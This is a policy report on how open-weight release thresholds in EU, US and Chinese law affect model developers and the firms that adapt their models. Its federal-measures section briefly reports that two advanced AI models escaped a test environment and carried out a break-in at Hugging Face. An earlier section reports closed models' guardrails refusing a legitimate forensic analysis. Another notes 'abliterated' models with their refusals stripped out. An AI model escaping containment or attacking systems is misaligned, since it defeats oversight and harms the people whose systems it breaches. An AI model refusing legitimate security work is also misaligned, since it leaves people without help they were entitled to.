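# How release thresholds for open-weight AI models affect their developers and the firms that adapt them

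## What open weights are, and the two kinds of release threshold

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Meta's Llama models and R1, from the Chinese firm DeepSeek, are open-weight. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5 are closed. Customers use them through online services and never receive the parameters.

Governments have started to put this difference into law. Some rules excuse a company from certain duties if it publishes its model openly enough. Others, in force or under discussion, restrict publication or add duties once a model passes a set level of computing power, size or capability. Both kinds of rule affect the companies that train models and the many firms that build products on models they did not train.

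### Weights, compute and fine-tuning

A language model has two main parts. The architecture is a fairly compact description of a series of calculations, and the weights are the numbers used in them. Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI, has about 1.04 trillion weights. During training, software runs huge quantities of text through the model and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to improve its predictions. Whatever the model has learned ends up in the weights, which is why *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) treats access to them as the part of a release that matters most for governance.

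According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Laws usually measure the scale of training in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The total over a training run is the model's training compute. This measure is convenient because a developer can count it before anyone tests the finished model, but it is only a proxy for what the model can do. Similarly, Özcan and colleagues note that models with substantially more parameters are often, but not reliably, more capable.

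Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on chosen data to improve its performance on a particular task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives legal drafting, medical note-taking and support for minority languages as examples. Economists who model the subject use the word more loosely, to mean any costly adaptation.

### From hosted access to full release

Most firms that use a closed model reach it through an API (application programming interface), which lets one company's software send requests to another's. The developer keeps the weights, runs the model on hardware it owns or rents, and usually charges by the token, a fragment of text. With an open-weight model, the user can host the model instead. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculated that running Llama 3.1 405B locally, one of the strongest open-weight models of early 2025, took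 between 8 and 12 high-end Nvidia processors. At roughly $25,000 each, these came to $200,000 to $300,000 before the cost of servers and electricity. The model was also available through an API at $5 per million tokens of input and $16 per million of output. Running an open model therefore costs money even when the weights are free, and many firms rent access from a hosting company instead of buying hardware.

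A developer that runs an API can monitor requests, limit them and block a customer at any time, but it can't do this to a copy of the model on someone else's machine. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes how this difference affected Hugging Face, whose website hosts most of the well-known open models, when it was investigating a break-in to its own systems in July 2026. The safety guardrails on leading closed models blocked the analysis because the evidence contained real attack commands. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Z.ai, on its own hardware. It worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours and kept its sensitive data in house.

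There are several steps between a model that nobody outside the company can access and one with everything public. The table follows the scale in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, except that the last row's example comes from *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026).

| Degree of openness | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Google's Flamingo |
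| Hosted access | Use the model inside one application | Midjourney v7 |
| API | Send requests from their own software | Claude 4 |
| API with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model, on the developer's terms | GPT-5 |
| Open weights | Download, run and modify the model | Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code, with restrictions | Also study the training process, within a licence | BLOOM |
| Fully open | The same, with no restriction on use | OLMo, from the research institute Ai2 |

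Releases do not always fit neatly on this scale. A developer can publish weights and withhold the training data, or publish nearly everything under a licence that forbids some uses. Meta's Llama licence, for example, restricts commercial use above certain numbers of users and bars anyone from using Llama to train a competing model, according to TechTarget's *A legal minefield*. Whether Llama counts as open therefore depends on whether openness is defined by the weights or by the licence. There is a similar dispute over training data. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, asks AI developers for "sufficiently detailed data information" but not for the complete data, and *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* reports that this compromise remains contested. The same work classifies OpenAI's gpt-oss models as "partially open", while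 the safety report calls them open-weight.

These disputes over terms matter a great deal once a legal exemption depends on them. In June 2026 the G7 digital ministers rejected the open/closed binary and called for shared language on AI openness. Economists have needed a simpler measure, and in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) represent the whole scale of openness as one number between 0 and 1, which they acknowledge is an abstraction.

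### A developer and a specialist

In this report, a developer is a firm that trains a general-purpose model and decides how openly to release it. A specialist is a firm that adapts that model to one field or task and uses or sells the result. In one such pair, Moonshot AI is the developer and Cursor, an American company that makes software for programmers, is the specialist.

In March 2026 Cursor released Composer 2, a model for writing and repairing code. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how its engineers compared several base models on coding knowledge and running speed, chose Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and trained it further in two stages. They first continued the original kind of training on a large, mostly code dataset. Then they used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts coding tasks and training reinforces whatever scored well. On Cursor's own benchmark,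 whose tasks come from its engineers' working sessions, Composer 2 scored 61.3. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), the previous Composer scored 44.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.2.

Cursor had not mentioned Kimi at the launch. After users discovered that the model was built on it, a Cursor vice president said that only about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model had come from the base, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). The figure is rough and comes from a company under criticism, and compute is not the same as value. But if it is roughly right, the specialist used about three times as much compute as the developer had. Adaptation can be a big investment, which is why the effect of release rules on specialists is worth studying.

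Although Kimi's weights are open, Moonshot said that Cursor was using the model under an authorised commercial partnership, through a hosting company called Fireworks AI (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). Cursor had its own reason to want a base model it could modify. It competes with Anthropic and OpenAI while depending on their models, and The Decoder points out that this leaves it little freedom over prices.

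Firms can change roles. SpaceX has since bought Cursor's parent company, and Cursor says it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceX's AI division, which would make it a developer too. According to a congressional report cited in Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk* (November 2026), Cursor was considering dropping Chinese models altogether.

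### Openness thresholds and release limits

The word "threshold" covers two different rules. An openness threshold is the degree of openness a model must reach to escape a cost or duty. The European Union's AI Act, for example, excuses open-source models from some documentation duties. A release limit is a level of compute, size or capability above which publishing the weights needs permission or brings extra duties. In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed outside audits for every model above a compute threshold, with power to stop the release of those that fail (quoted in BeInCrypto's *Dario Amodei Demands Power to Block Unsafe AI*).

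A developer with a finished model can sell access through an API or publish the weights. An openness threshold gives it a reason to publish, because publishing saves it the cost of the duty. A release limit that the model exceeds gives it a reason to hold the weights back or publish a smaller model, because publishing would bring an audit or a refusal. Raising an openness threshold makes the rule stricter because fewer releases qualify, while raising a release limit makes it looser because more models fall below it.

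One law can contain both kinds of threshold. The AI Act's exemption for open models largely lapses for those that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, so the developer of a very large model may gain little from openness. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* combines the two differently. It proposes giving American laboratories the antitrust protection they want for cooperating on security, in exchange for publishing capable open-weight models on a regular schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

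Public debate often confuses the two kinds of threshold with each other and with rules that are not thresholds, as it did in July 2026. Moonshot had just announced Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a much lower price, and the Trump administration was considering sanctions on Chinese laboratories. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes the letter that followed, in which Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies urged Washington not to restrict open weights. The letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), warns against "premature restrictions on open models". Anthropic did not sign, and its CEO, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never sought a ban on open weights as a category and wanted safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

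At least three rules were under discussion: sanctions on models from one country, a ban on open weights in general, and a capability test for every strong model. An opinion about one settles little about the others. For example, a reader could agree with both an August article from Brookings, the Washington research institute, which opposes banning Chinese open-weight models on the ground that bans weaken the incentive to innovate, and an article in Tech Policy Press, which favours outlawing open-weight models that have failed a safety assessment.

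Amodei's reply leaves a difficulty, because a test that applies equally to open and closed models can still weigh more heavily on open ones. Xataka's *Frenar la IA suena a proteger a la humanidad* (2026), a Spanish article on a later proposal of Amodei's, explains that the owner of a closed model controls every copy and can vouch for its safeguards, whereas anyone can strip the safeguards from published weights. Hardly any open-weight model could pass a test of whether its safeguards hold, but a model of moderate ability could comfortably pass a test of how dangerous it is without them. OpenAI did something like the second test before releasing gpt-oss. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it deliberately fine-tuned the models for harmful use and reported that they still fell short of its threshold for high capability. So a testing rule may amount to a ban on open release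 for some models and a modest expense for others.

### What a penalty can be

A threshold changes behaviour only if missing or crossing it has a downside. The most obvious downside is a fine, which a developer will weigh by its size and the chance of having to pay it.

With a compliance cost, by contrast, a developer can legally keep its model closed if it does the paperwork that an open model would avoid. Qiu and colleagues combine these costs into a single lump sum, which a developer pays in full however far it falls short of the openness threshold.

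Delaying a release can hurt a developer as much as the expense of testing. Moonshot scheduled the weights of Kimi K3 for release on 27 July 2026, four months after Cursor launched a product built on Kimi K2.5. At that pace, three months of compulsory testing would take up much of the time before a model's successor arrived. The delay would probably hurt a smaller company more, because it has fewer other products to sell in the meantime.

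The heaviest penalty is being refused a licence, which leaves the developer with no lawful way to publish. Such licensing is under discussion in the United States. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any scheme should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

### Why nobody can take weights back

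Amodei's essay called for the release of unsafe models to be "blocked or reversed". The developer of a closed model can reverse a release by switching off the API, but reversing the release of open weights is not practical. Websites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete their copies, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a real obstacle for casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded the weights can keep them and pass them on. Faults in open models are also harder to fix, because the developer can only publish a new version and hope that people adopt it, whereas the developer of a closed model can correct a fault for every user at once.

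Licence terms are a weak substitute for control. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence explicitly prohibited this. Safeguards built into a model can also be removed. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that a search of Hugging Face for "abliterated" models, whose tendency to refuse requests has been removed, returns more than 8,000 results. The companies behind the July letter concede that developers cannot control weights after releasing them. The article in Tech Policy Press replies that most people need a hosting site or a cloud company to obtain and run a large model, and that a government can regulate those services. Such regulation would make a banned model harder to use, but would not recall the released weights.

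A release limit therefore has to be enforced before publication. A fine afterwards may deter the next developer, but it cannot recall weights that are already published. An openness threshold can rely on later penalties, because a developer that has published too little can always publish more. This asymmetry also gives developers a reason to wait when the rules may soon change, since a company can open a closed model later but cannot close one it has published, although it can still keep the successor closed.

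Either kind of threshold raises three questions. Do developers respond by releasing the full weights, a weaker model, access through an API, or nothing? How much do specialists then invest in adapting what they can get, given that a firm that receives the weights may also have to pay to run them? And who gains or loses among developers, specialists, and the people who use the result or are exposed to it?

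## The thresholds and penalties in force or proposed

The European Union has the clearest openness threshold in force, but open models above a set compute level get no special treatment. California and New York set a higher compute level and make no exception for open models. China has proposed export controls on its largest models that would be looser for developers that publish them.

| Rule and status | What officials measure, and the level | What meeting or crossing it triggers | Maximum penalty | Effect of open release on the developer |
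|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, open-source exemption (in force) | Licence terms, absence of charges, and public weights, architecture and usage information | Relief from two documentation duties and from appointing an EU representative | For breaching a duty that still applies: 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Helps, for models without systemic risk |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk (in force) | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | The same | No help, because the exemption lapses |
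| California, SB 53 (in force) | Training compute above 10^26 FLOP, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Public safety framework, release reports, incident reports | $1 million per violation | No exemption |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | The same compute and revenue levels | Similar duties, with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No exemption |
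| China, export catalogue (draft) | Any one of 10^26 FLOP, 2 trillion parameters or a global top-10 ranking | A licence to send weights or other core technology abroad | Refusal of the licence, and existing trade-law penalties for exporting without one | Helps, through automatic licences |

### The European exemption

The AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, which the European Commission interprets in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). According to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025), a model counts as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10^23 FLOP to train it and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

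Article 53 of the Act requires the developer of such a model to keep technical documentation ready for regulators, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. A developer that releases its model openly enough does not have to keep the documentation or inform the other firms, but it still needs the copyright policy and the training summary. Under Article 54, an open developer based outside the EU also does not need a representative there.

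The reward for openness is therefore fairly small. A company that sells access to a closed model probably writes much of this documentation for its customers anyway. The penalty *p* in Qiu and colleagues' model corresponds to the cost of the documents and, for a foreign company, of the representative. The fine matters mainly to a developer that wrongly claims the exemption and skips the documents.

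To qualify, a developer has to publish the weights, the architecture and information on usage, under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model. The Commission's guidelines list licence terms that disqualify a release:

- a limit to research or non-commercial use
- a ban on redistributing the model
- restrictions that begin once a licensee has a certain number of users
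- a requirement to obtain a separate licence for particular commercial uses

Meta's Llama models, whose licence has a user limit of this kind, probably fail the test. A developer may still require attribution, and may forbid dangerous uses if the terms are proportionate and don't discriminate between users.

Charging for the model ends the exemption too, as CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* notes. A developer fails this condition if it gives the model to academics but charges businesses, or if people can get the model only through a site that charges fees or carries paid advertising. Collecting users' personal data in exchange for access can also count as payment. Optional extras are allowed, so a company can still follow the common practice of publishing its weights and selling API access to the same model.

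### Where openness stops helping in Europe

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, the Commission presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. It can argue that the model is less dangerous than others trained with that much compute, but it bears the burden of persuasion. The Commission can also designate a model below the level, taking into account its number of parameters, its benchmark results and how many businesses use it.

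The developer of a model with systemic risk loses the open-source exemption and, under Article 55, must test the model (including with deliberate attacks), assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. In practice, the exemption covers models trained with between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, and the largest open models exceed that range. According to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, the research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs for Chinese models used roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the European threshold.

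One of these duties does become lighter for an open model. Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Under the Code, a company has to guard its weights only until it publishes them. It also doesn't have to guard a model that is less capable than one already available for download, so one company's open release can reduce another's security costs.

### Fines and enforcement in Europe

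The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers that had put a model on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Freshfields notes in *EU AI Act unpacked #27* that the Commission's guidelines are not binding but that it will base its enforcement on them. A developer can therefore challenge in court the Commission's view of what counts as an open licence, though at some risk. In *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the draft and final versions, the law firm Orrick expects the guidelines to keep changing as the technology does.

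Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum therefore applies to any company with a turnover below €500 million. For a startup with a turnover of €20 million, that is three-quarters of its sales for the year. Fines must be proportionate, so the Commission would be unlikely to fine a startup that much, but the legal risk relative to size is still much larger for a small developer.

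Under Article 93, the Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Such an order is a heavier threat than the fine to the developer of a closed model, because it would end sales in Europe, but it would stop only further official distribution of an open model.

### State laws in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European threshold, including any later fine-tuning by the same developer. Developers of these models must publish a report when they deploy a new one and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to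 $1 million per violation from these larger developers.

SB 53 makes no exception for open models. It defines deploying a model to include making it available for others to modify or copy, so a developer owes the same report for publishing weights as for opening an API. Openness affects one part of the framework, in which a large developer must explain how it protects unreleased weights. That requirement no longer covers weights once the developer publishes them.

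New York's RAISE Act has the same compute and revenue thresholds, following amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul agreed with the legislature. It has no exemption for open models either. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the version the legislature first passed.

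These penalties are small for the companies concerned. Only a developer with more than $500 million in revenue can face the Californian penalty, so $1 million is less than 0.2% of its annual revenue. The penalty is unlikely to have much influence on whether a company publishes a model's weights. The work of preparing the documents or the embarrassment of a public lawsuit could well matter more, but a company faces these whether its release is open or closed.

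California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers of models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million to train to be able to shut down every copy under their control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

### Federal measures in the United States

The US federal government does not limit the release of open-weight models. The closest it came was an export rule issued in January 2025 and withdrawn that May. The rule restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but it excluded open-weight models, according to *Biden administration unveils global AI export controls*.

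In August 2026 the White House was working with developers on a framework for testing advanced models. Participation was voluntary, so a developer that stayed out would face no legal penalty. Several news outlets reported that open models would be exempt. But Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026), citing people familiar with a meeting on the subject, reported on 5 August that the framework excluded open models for the time being and could include them later. The report came shortly after OpenAI announced that two of its most advanced models had escaped a closed test environment and carried out the July break-in at Hugging Face. Both were closed models, which may help explain why the testing effort began with closed models.

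Proposals in Congress take different approaches. One bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would regulate the deployment of frontier models. The 22 July text defines risk mitigation as acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its level of catastrophic risk. This balancing test would be hard to apply to open weights, because the benefits of an open release include everything that other firms build on it, while the risks include uses that the developer can no longer stop.

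The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, by contrast, would promote open models. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152* (2026) lists the bill as introduced on 27 August 2026. It passed a House subcommittee on 1 September, according to the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans' *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), and next goes to the full committee. The bill would direct the Department of Commerce to find out what prevents companies from adopting American open models and help remove those barriers. The department would also assess the risks of models from "foreign adversaries" and publish comparisons of their cost, adoption and performance with those of American open models.

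As Evans' office describes it, the bill sets no compute threshold and does not fine developers for keeping their weights closed. It would affect developers through demand. If government support brings more users to American open models, publishing weights becomes a little more attractive. If the assessments discourage companies from using Chinese models, specialists such as Cursor have fewer base models to choose from.

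### China's draft export catalogue

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement 48. It proposes adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. For large models, the licence requirement would cover the weights and other core technology, such as key checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, architecture design and methods for faster training.

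Reports disagree about which models need a licence. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the controls as covering models trained on "important data" that also have at least 2 trillion parameters or a top-10 ranking. Chinese regulators use "important data" for information whose leak might endanger national security, the economy or public safety. By this account, a company that trained only on ordinary public data could export a model of any size without a licence.

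Lawyers who worked from the draft text read it differently. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists training on important data as one ground for control and the model's compute, size or rank as another. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm JT&N, describes compute, size and rank as alternative conditions. It also explains an exception for developers whose training data contained no more than 0.1% important data and who meet several other requirements. The exception lifts only the control based on data, so a model over 2 trillion parameters would still need a licence. ChinaTalk also says any one of the three conditions is enough to trigger control. The newspaper seems to have merged two separate entries in the catalogue.

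The three conditions are:

- training compute of at least 10^26 FLOP
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- a place in the global top ten

No released Chinese model had reached the compute threshold by 20 October, according to ChinaTalk. However, Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 already exceed the size threshold.

A model can exceed the parameter threshold but fall far below the compute threshold if it uses a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a small part of the network is active for any given piece of text. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens in the training data. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 trillion parameters, of which 100 billion are active at a time, on 30 trillion tokens. The compute is 6 × 10^11 × (3 × 10^13), or 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a fifth of the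 limit. If all 2 trillion parameters were active, the same training would take 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP, more than three times the limit. Chinese developers are short of computing power and often use this design, so a compute limit alone would miss their largest models. ChinaTalk adds that the number of parameters is a design choice, so a developer could build a model with just under 2 trillion.

The ranking is the least predictable condition. A model meets it by placing in the top ten in public evaluations of overall performance, a specialised ability, volume of use, safety, training efficiency or another measure. The draft names no ranking body, and the existing ones often disagree. A popular but unremarkable model might meet the condition on volume of use. Akin notes that the ranking applies at the time of export, so a developer may not know whether it needs a licence until the model is ready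 to ship. The condition does not go out of date, because the number of places stays at ten, whereas fixed levels catch more and more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper.

### How the Chinese draft treats open models

Under the draft, whether a developer needs a licence for a model that meets one of the conditions on compute, size or rank would depend on how the model leaves China. IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reprints in full the questions and answers in which the Ministry of Commerce set out this position.

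| How foreign users get the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, app or website run from China | No export licence needed |
| As a lightweight version on their own device | No export licence needed |
| From weights that are already public | No export licence needed |
| From a new open release | Automatic licence |
| From the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence may apply |
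| From weights delivered privately for use on their own servers | Ordinary licence |

The ministry says automatic licensing would basically let an export go ahead as soon as the company files for it. Publishing weights openly would therefore be easier for a Chinese developer than selling them to a single foreign customer. This is unusual for an export control, but it makes sense if the government wants Chinese models to spread and doesn't want foreign companies to acquire exclusive technology. A foreign specialist that wanted a large Chinese model under a private contract might have to wait for a licence, unless the developer also published the weights.

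The automatic licence covers only technologies on the restricted list, and the draft puts models trained on China's "core data", a more sensitive category than important data, on the prohibited list. A developer that publishes its weights may still need an ordinary licence to send private training code or unreleased checkpoints abroad. JT&N warns companies not to treat the automatic licences as already available, since the details depend on the final text.

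Since 16 October, a temporary rule has required companies to register with the ministry before transferring ownership of a listed technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad or passing control of it to a foreign owner. The announcement does not list open release as a separate case, but ChinaTalk points out that the form has a question about exports made without a contract, which could include publishing weights. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* relays a statement from a social media account run by China's state broadcaster that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October. The broadcaster has an interest in reassuring the industry, and two companies in one week are a small sample, but registration evidently has not stopped open release.

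The consultation closed on 15 November. Two days later, Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* still described the controls as a draft, and the ministry does not appear to have published a final catalogue by early December. Registration is therefore the only part that binds companies for now, although Alibaba has already released its newest flagship model without weights.

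If a Chinese developer openly released a model with 2.4 trillion parameters and 2 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute, the EU would presume that it poses systemic risk, and the open release would not reduce the developer's obligations. California's SB 53 would not apply, because the model's training compute is a fifth of the law's threshold. The Chinese draft would require a licence because of the model's size but grant it automatically because of the open release.

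### Rival definitions of open source

A developer that wants an exemption has to know what counts as open, and the existing definitions conflict. The Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition, published in October 2024, requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must also release the weights, the code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

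The European conditions are looser about data and code than the Open Source Initiative's definition. The developer does not have to publish its training code and, like closed developers, must publish only a summary of its training content. A licence that forbids using the model to develop weapons can also qualify in Europe, but it fails the Initiative's definition because users are not free to use the model for any purpose. The Commission is stricter about charging, since a developer that charges for its model loses the European exemption, while open-source licences have always allowed people to sell copies of software.

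Neither definition is simply a stricter version of the other, so a single change can move a developer towards one and away from the other. This is a problem for Qiu and colleagues' single scale of openness. It also means that the cheapest way to meet a threshold may be to rewrite the licence. For example, Meta could remove the limit on user numbers from Llama's licence without publishing anything more about how it trained the models.

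The Chinese draft has no such checklist and exempts any technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. The American bill also requires a "qualified open model" to come from American developers, and excludes models from "covered nations" or from companies those nations control.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a different status under almost every definition. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) reports that DeepSeek published the model's full weights under the permissive MIT licence. The article concludes that the model is in the public domain under the Chinese draft, so its place in the global top ten has no practical effect. The licence would also meet the conditions for the European exemption, but the exemption would lapse if the model's training compute exceeded 10^25 FLOP. To meet the Open Source Initiative's definition, DeepSeek would also have to publish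 its training code and describe its data in detail. The model could not be a qualified open model under the American bill, whatever DeepSeek published, because the company is Chinese.

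## Why developers release or withhold weights when no rule applies

A release threshold adds a burden to a decision developers already have to make. A company that gains a lot by publishing its weights will do so with or without an exemption, and a small penalty for withholding them won't persuade a company that would lose a lot by publishing. The effect of a rule therefore depends on what the developer would gain or lose by publishing if the rule didn't exist.

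The rules in force so far put little pressure on developers to release or withhold weights. The European exemption saves some paperwork, and the laws in California and New York treat open and closed models alike. Most releases up to late 2026 are therefore reasonable evidence of what developers do without regulatory pressure.

### What release costs and what it brings in

The largest cost of releasing weights is usually lost API income. While a developer is the only company with the weights, it can charge well above the cost of running the model. Once the weights are public, any hosting company can offer the same model, and competition pushes the price down towards the cost of the hardware and electricity. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, a September 2026 review by the software analyst firm RedMonk, quotes Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, as saying, "If I spent billions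 to build it, I wouldn't give it away." Rivals can also fine-tune the published model and sell the result, or study it to improve their own.

In return, the developer gets users. Technically, a newsletter about software, reports that Alibaba's Qwen models passed a billion downloads on Hugging Face by March 2026. It also cites a project tracking open models, which put Qwen's share of new models built from existing ones at 70%, while Llama's fell from about 40% to around 10%. Some users of a free model will buy related services, and what users learn may help the developer build its next model. A popular open model also improves a company's reputation with researchers, engineers and politicians.

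As an invented example, suppose a developer earns $100 million a year from its API. If it publishes the weights, it keeps $20 million of that from customers who still prefer to buy from it, earns $30 million from related services, and expects $40 million in improvements to its next model. Rivals' use of the weights costs it $10 million. Release is worth $80 million, less than the API earns, so the developer stays closed. A developer with a weaker model earns only $50 million from its API and would keep $10 million of it after release. If the other figures are the same, release is worth $70 million, so it publishes. A duty that cost closed developers $25 million a year would lead the stronger developer to publish too, because staying closed would then be worth only $75 million. The weaker developer would still publish.

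### Releasing now or waiting

A developer can also postpone the decision. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) models a profit-maximising firm that chooses in each period whether to keep its model closed or publish it for good. If it keeps the model closed, it earns income from licences or API access and can choose again in the next period. If it publishes, it gives up that income, but outsiders' improvements make the technology advance faster, and the firm benefits because its own products use it.

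Releasing weights is profitable only under a limited range of conditions. This may be because the more a firm already earns from its technology, the more it gives up by publishing it.

Habibi measures a firm's size by its share of all the applications that could use the technology, and predicts that firms between the extremes have the strongest reason to publish. A cruder calculation than Habibi's model gives the same pattern. Let *s* be the firm's share of applications. Outsiders own the remaining 1 − *s*, so both the improvements they contribute and the licence fees they would have paid are proportional to 1 − *s*. The firm captures a share *s* of the improvements' value. If the improvements are worth up to 10 and the fees up to 4, the net gain from release is (1 − *s*)(10*s* − 4).

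- At *s* = 0.2 the gain is −1.6. The firm loses the fees and has few products that benefit from the improvements.
- At *s* = 0.7 the gain is 0.9, its highest value.
- At *s* = 0.95 the gain is less than 0.3, because there are hardly any outsiders left to contribute. A small fixed cost of release would be enough to keep the firm closed.

In a regression on 86 AI models, Habibi also found that developers were less likely to publish a model that performed much better than its rivals, and that large technology companies were more likely to publish than other firms. The result for large companies fits the rising half of the curve but does not test the falling half, since no company owns most of the applications that could use a language model. Large companies also differ from startups in other ways, such as having other businesses to pay for the research. Habibi found as well that research activity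 increased after Meta released Llama, which supports the assumption that outsiders contribute but does not show how much of the benefit went to Meta.

### Giving the model away to sell something else

A company can profit from a free model by selling something the model's users need, which economists call a complement. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, summarise a theory of this kind by Leisten (2025). In this theory, a closed developer sells access to its model and to applications built on it, while an open developer gives the model away and earns money from a complementary service, such as hosting or partnerships with large companies. Openness can be more profitable if the service has a high enough margin and other firms' applications bring it more customers.

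For example, a closed developer with 1,000 customers and a profit of $20 on each earns $20,000. If it gives the model away, 5,000 firms use it, and one in ten buys hosting from the developer at a profit of $50, which comes to $25,000, so the developer should publish. But if competing hosts force the profit on hosting down to $30, it earns only $15,000 and should stay closed. The theory depends on the developer having a service that others can't easily copy.

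Companies have profited from ordinary open-source software before. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), Microsoft moved from open hostility towards Linux to supporting it on its cloud platform, and Amazon built a business around database engines that it did not own. Cheaper software lowered the cost of providing their services and increased demand for them. But those companies mostly profited from software that others had written, whereas the developer of an open AI model also has to pay to train it.

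The companies that publish models fit the theory fairly well. RedMonk points out that Nvidia sells hardware, IBM sells consulting and software, and Alibaba and Google sell cloud computing, so each gains when more people use AI models. Google and Meta also have advertising profits to spend. Startups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have no comparable business, and RedMonk expects them to face more questions about how they will pay for their models.

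A licence can protect the paid service that a developer sells alongside its open weights. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* describes the terms of a model whose weights Meta published in October 2026. A business with more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement with Meta before it can sell access to the model through an API. Small firms can use the model freely, but a large cloud company can't use it to undercut Meta. This requirement probably also disqualifies the model from the European open-source exemption, which Meta evidently valued less than control over hosting.

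### What Jamison and Yu measured

Jamison and Yu, of the University of Florida, tried to estimate how much of developers' reason for openness comes from immediate returns and how much from later ones. They studied 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and OpenAI, from July 2023 to October 2025. For each model, they counted how many developers on Hugging Face built on it each month. The median was 8, the mean about 23 and the highest 534. They measured quality with an index of benchmark results published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, on a scale from 0 to 1. The median was 0.169 and the highest 0.575.

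They also scored each model's openness by hand, giving it 0, 0.5 or 1 on six dimensions and taking the average.

| Dimension | What earns a full point | What earns less |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Anyone can download them | No model in the sample |
| Licence | A standard open licence such as Apache 2.0 or MIT | A custom licence with limits on use (0.5) or a research-only licence (0) |
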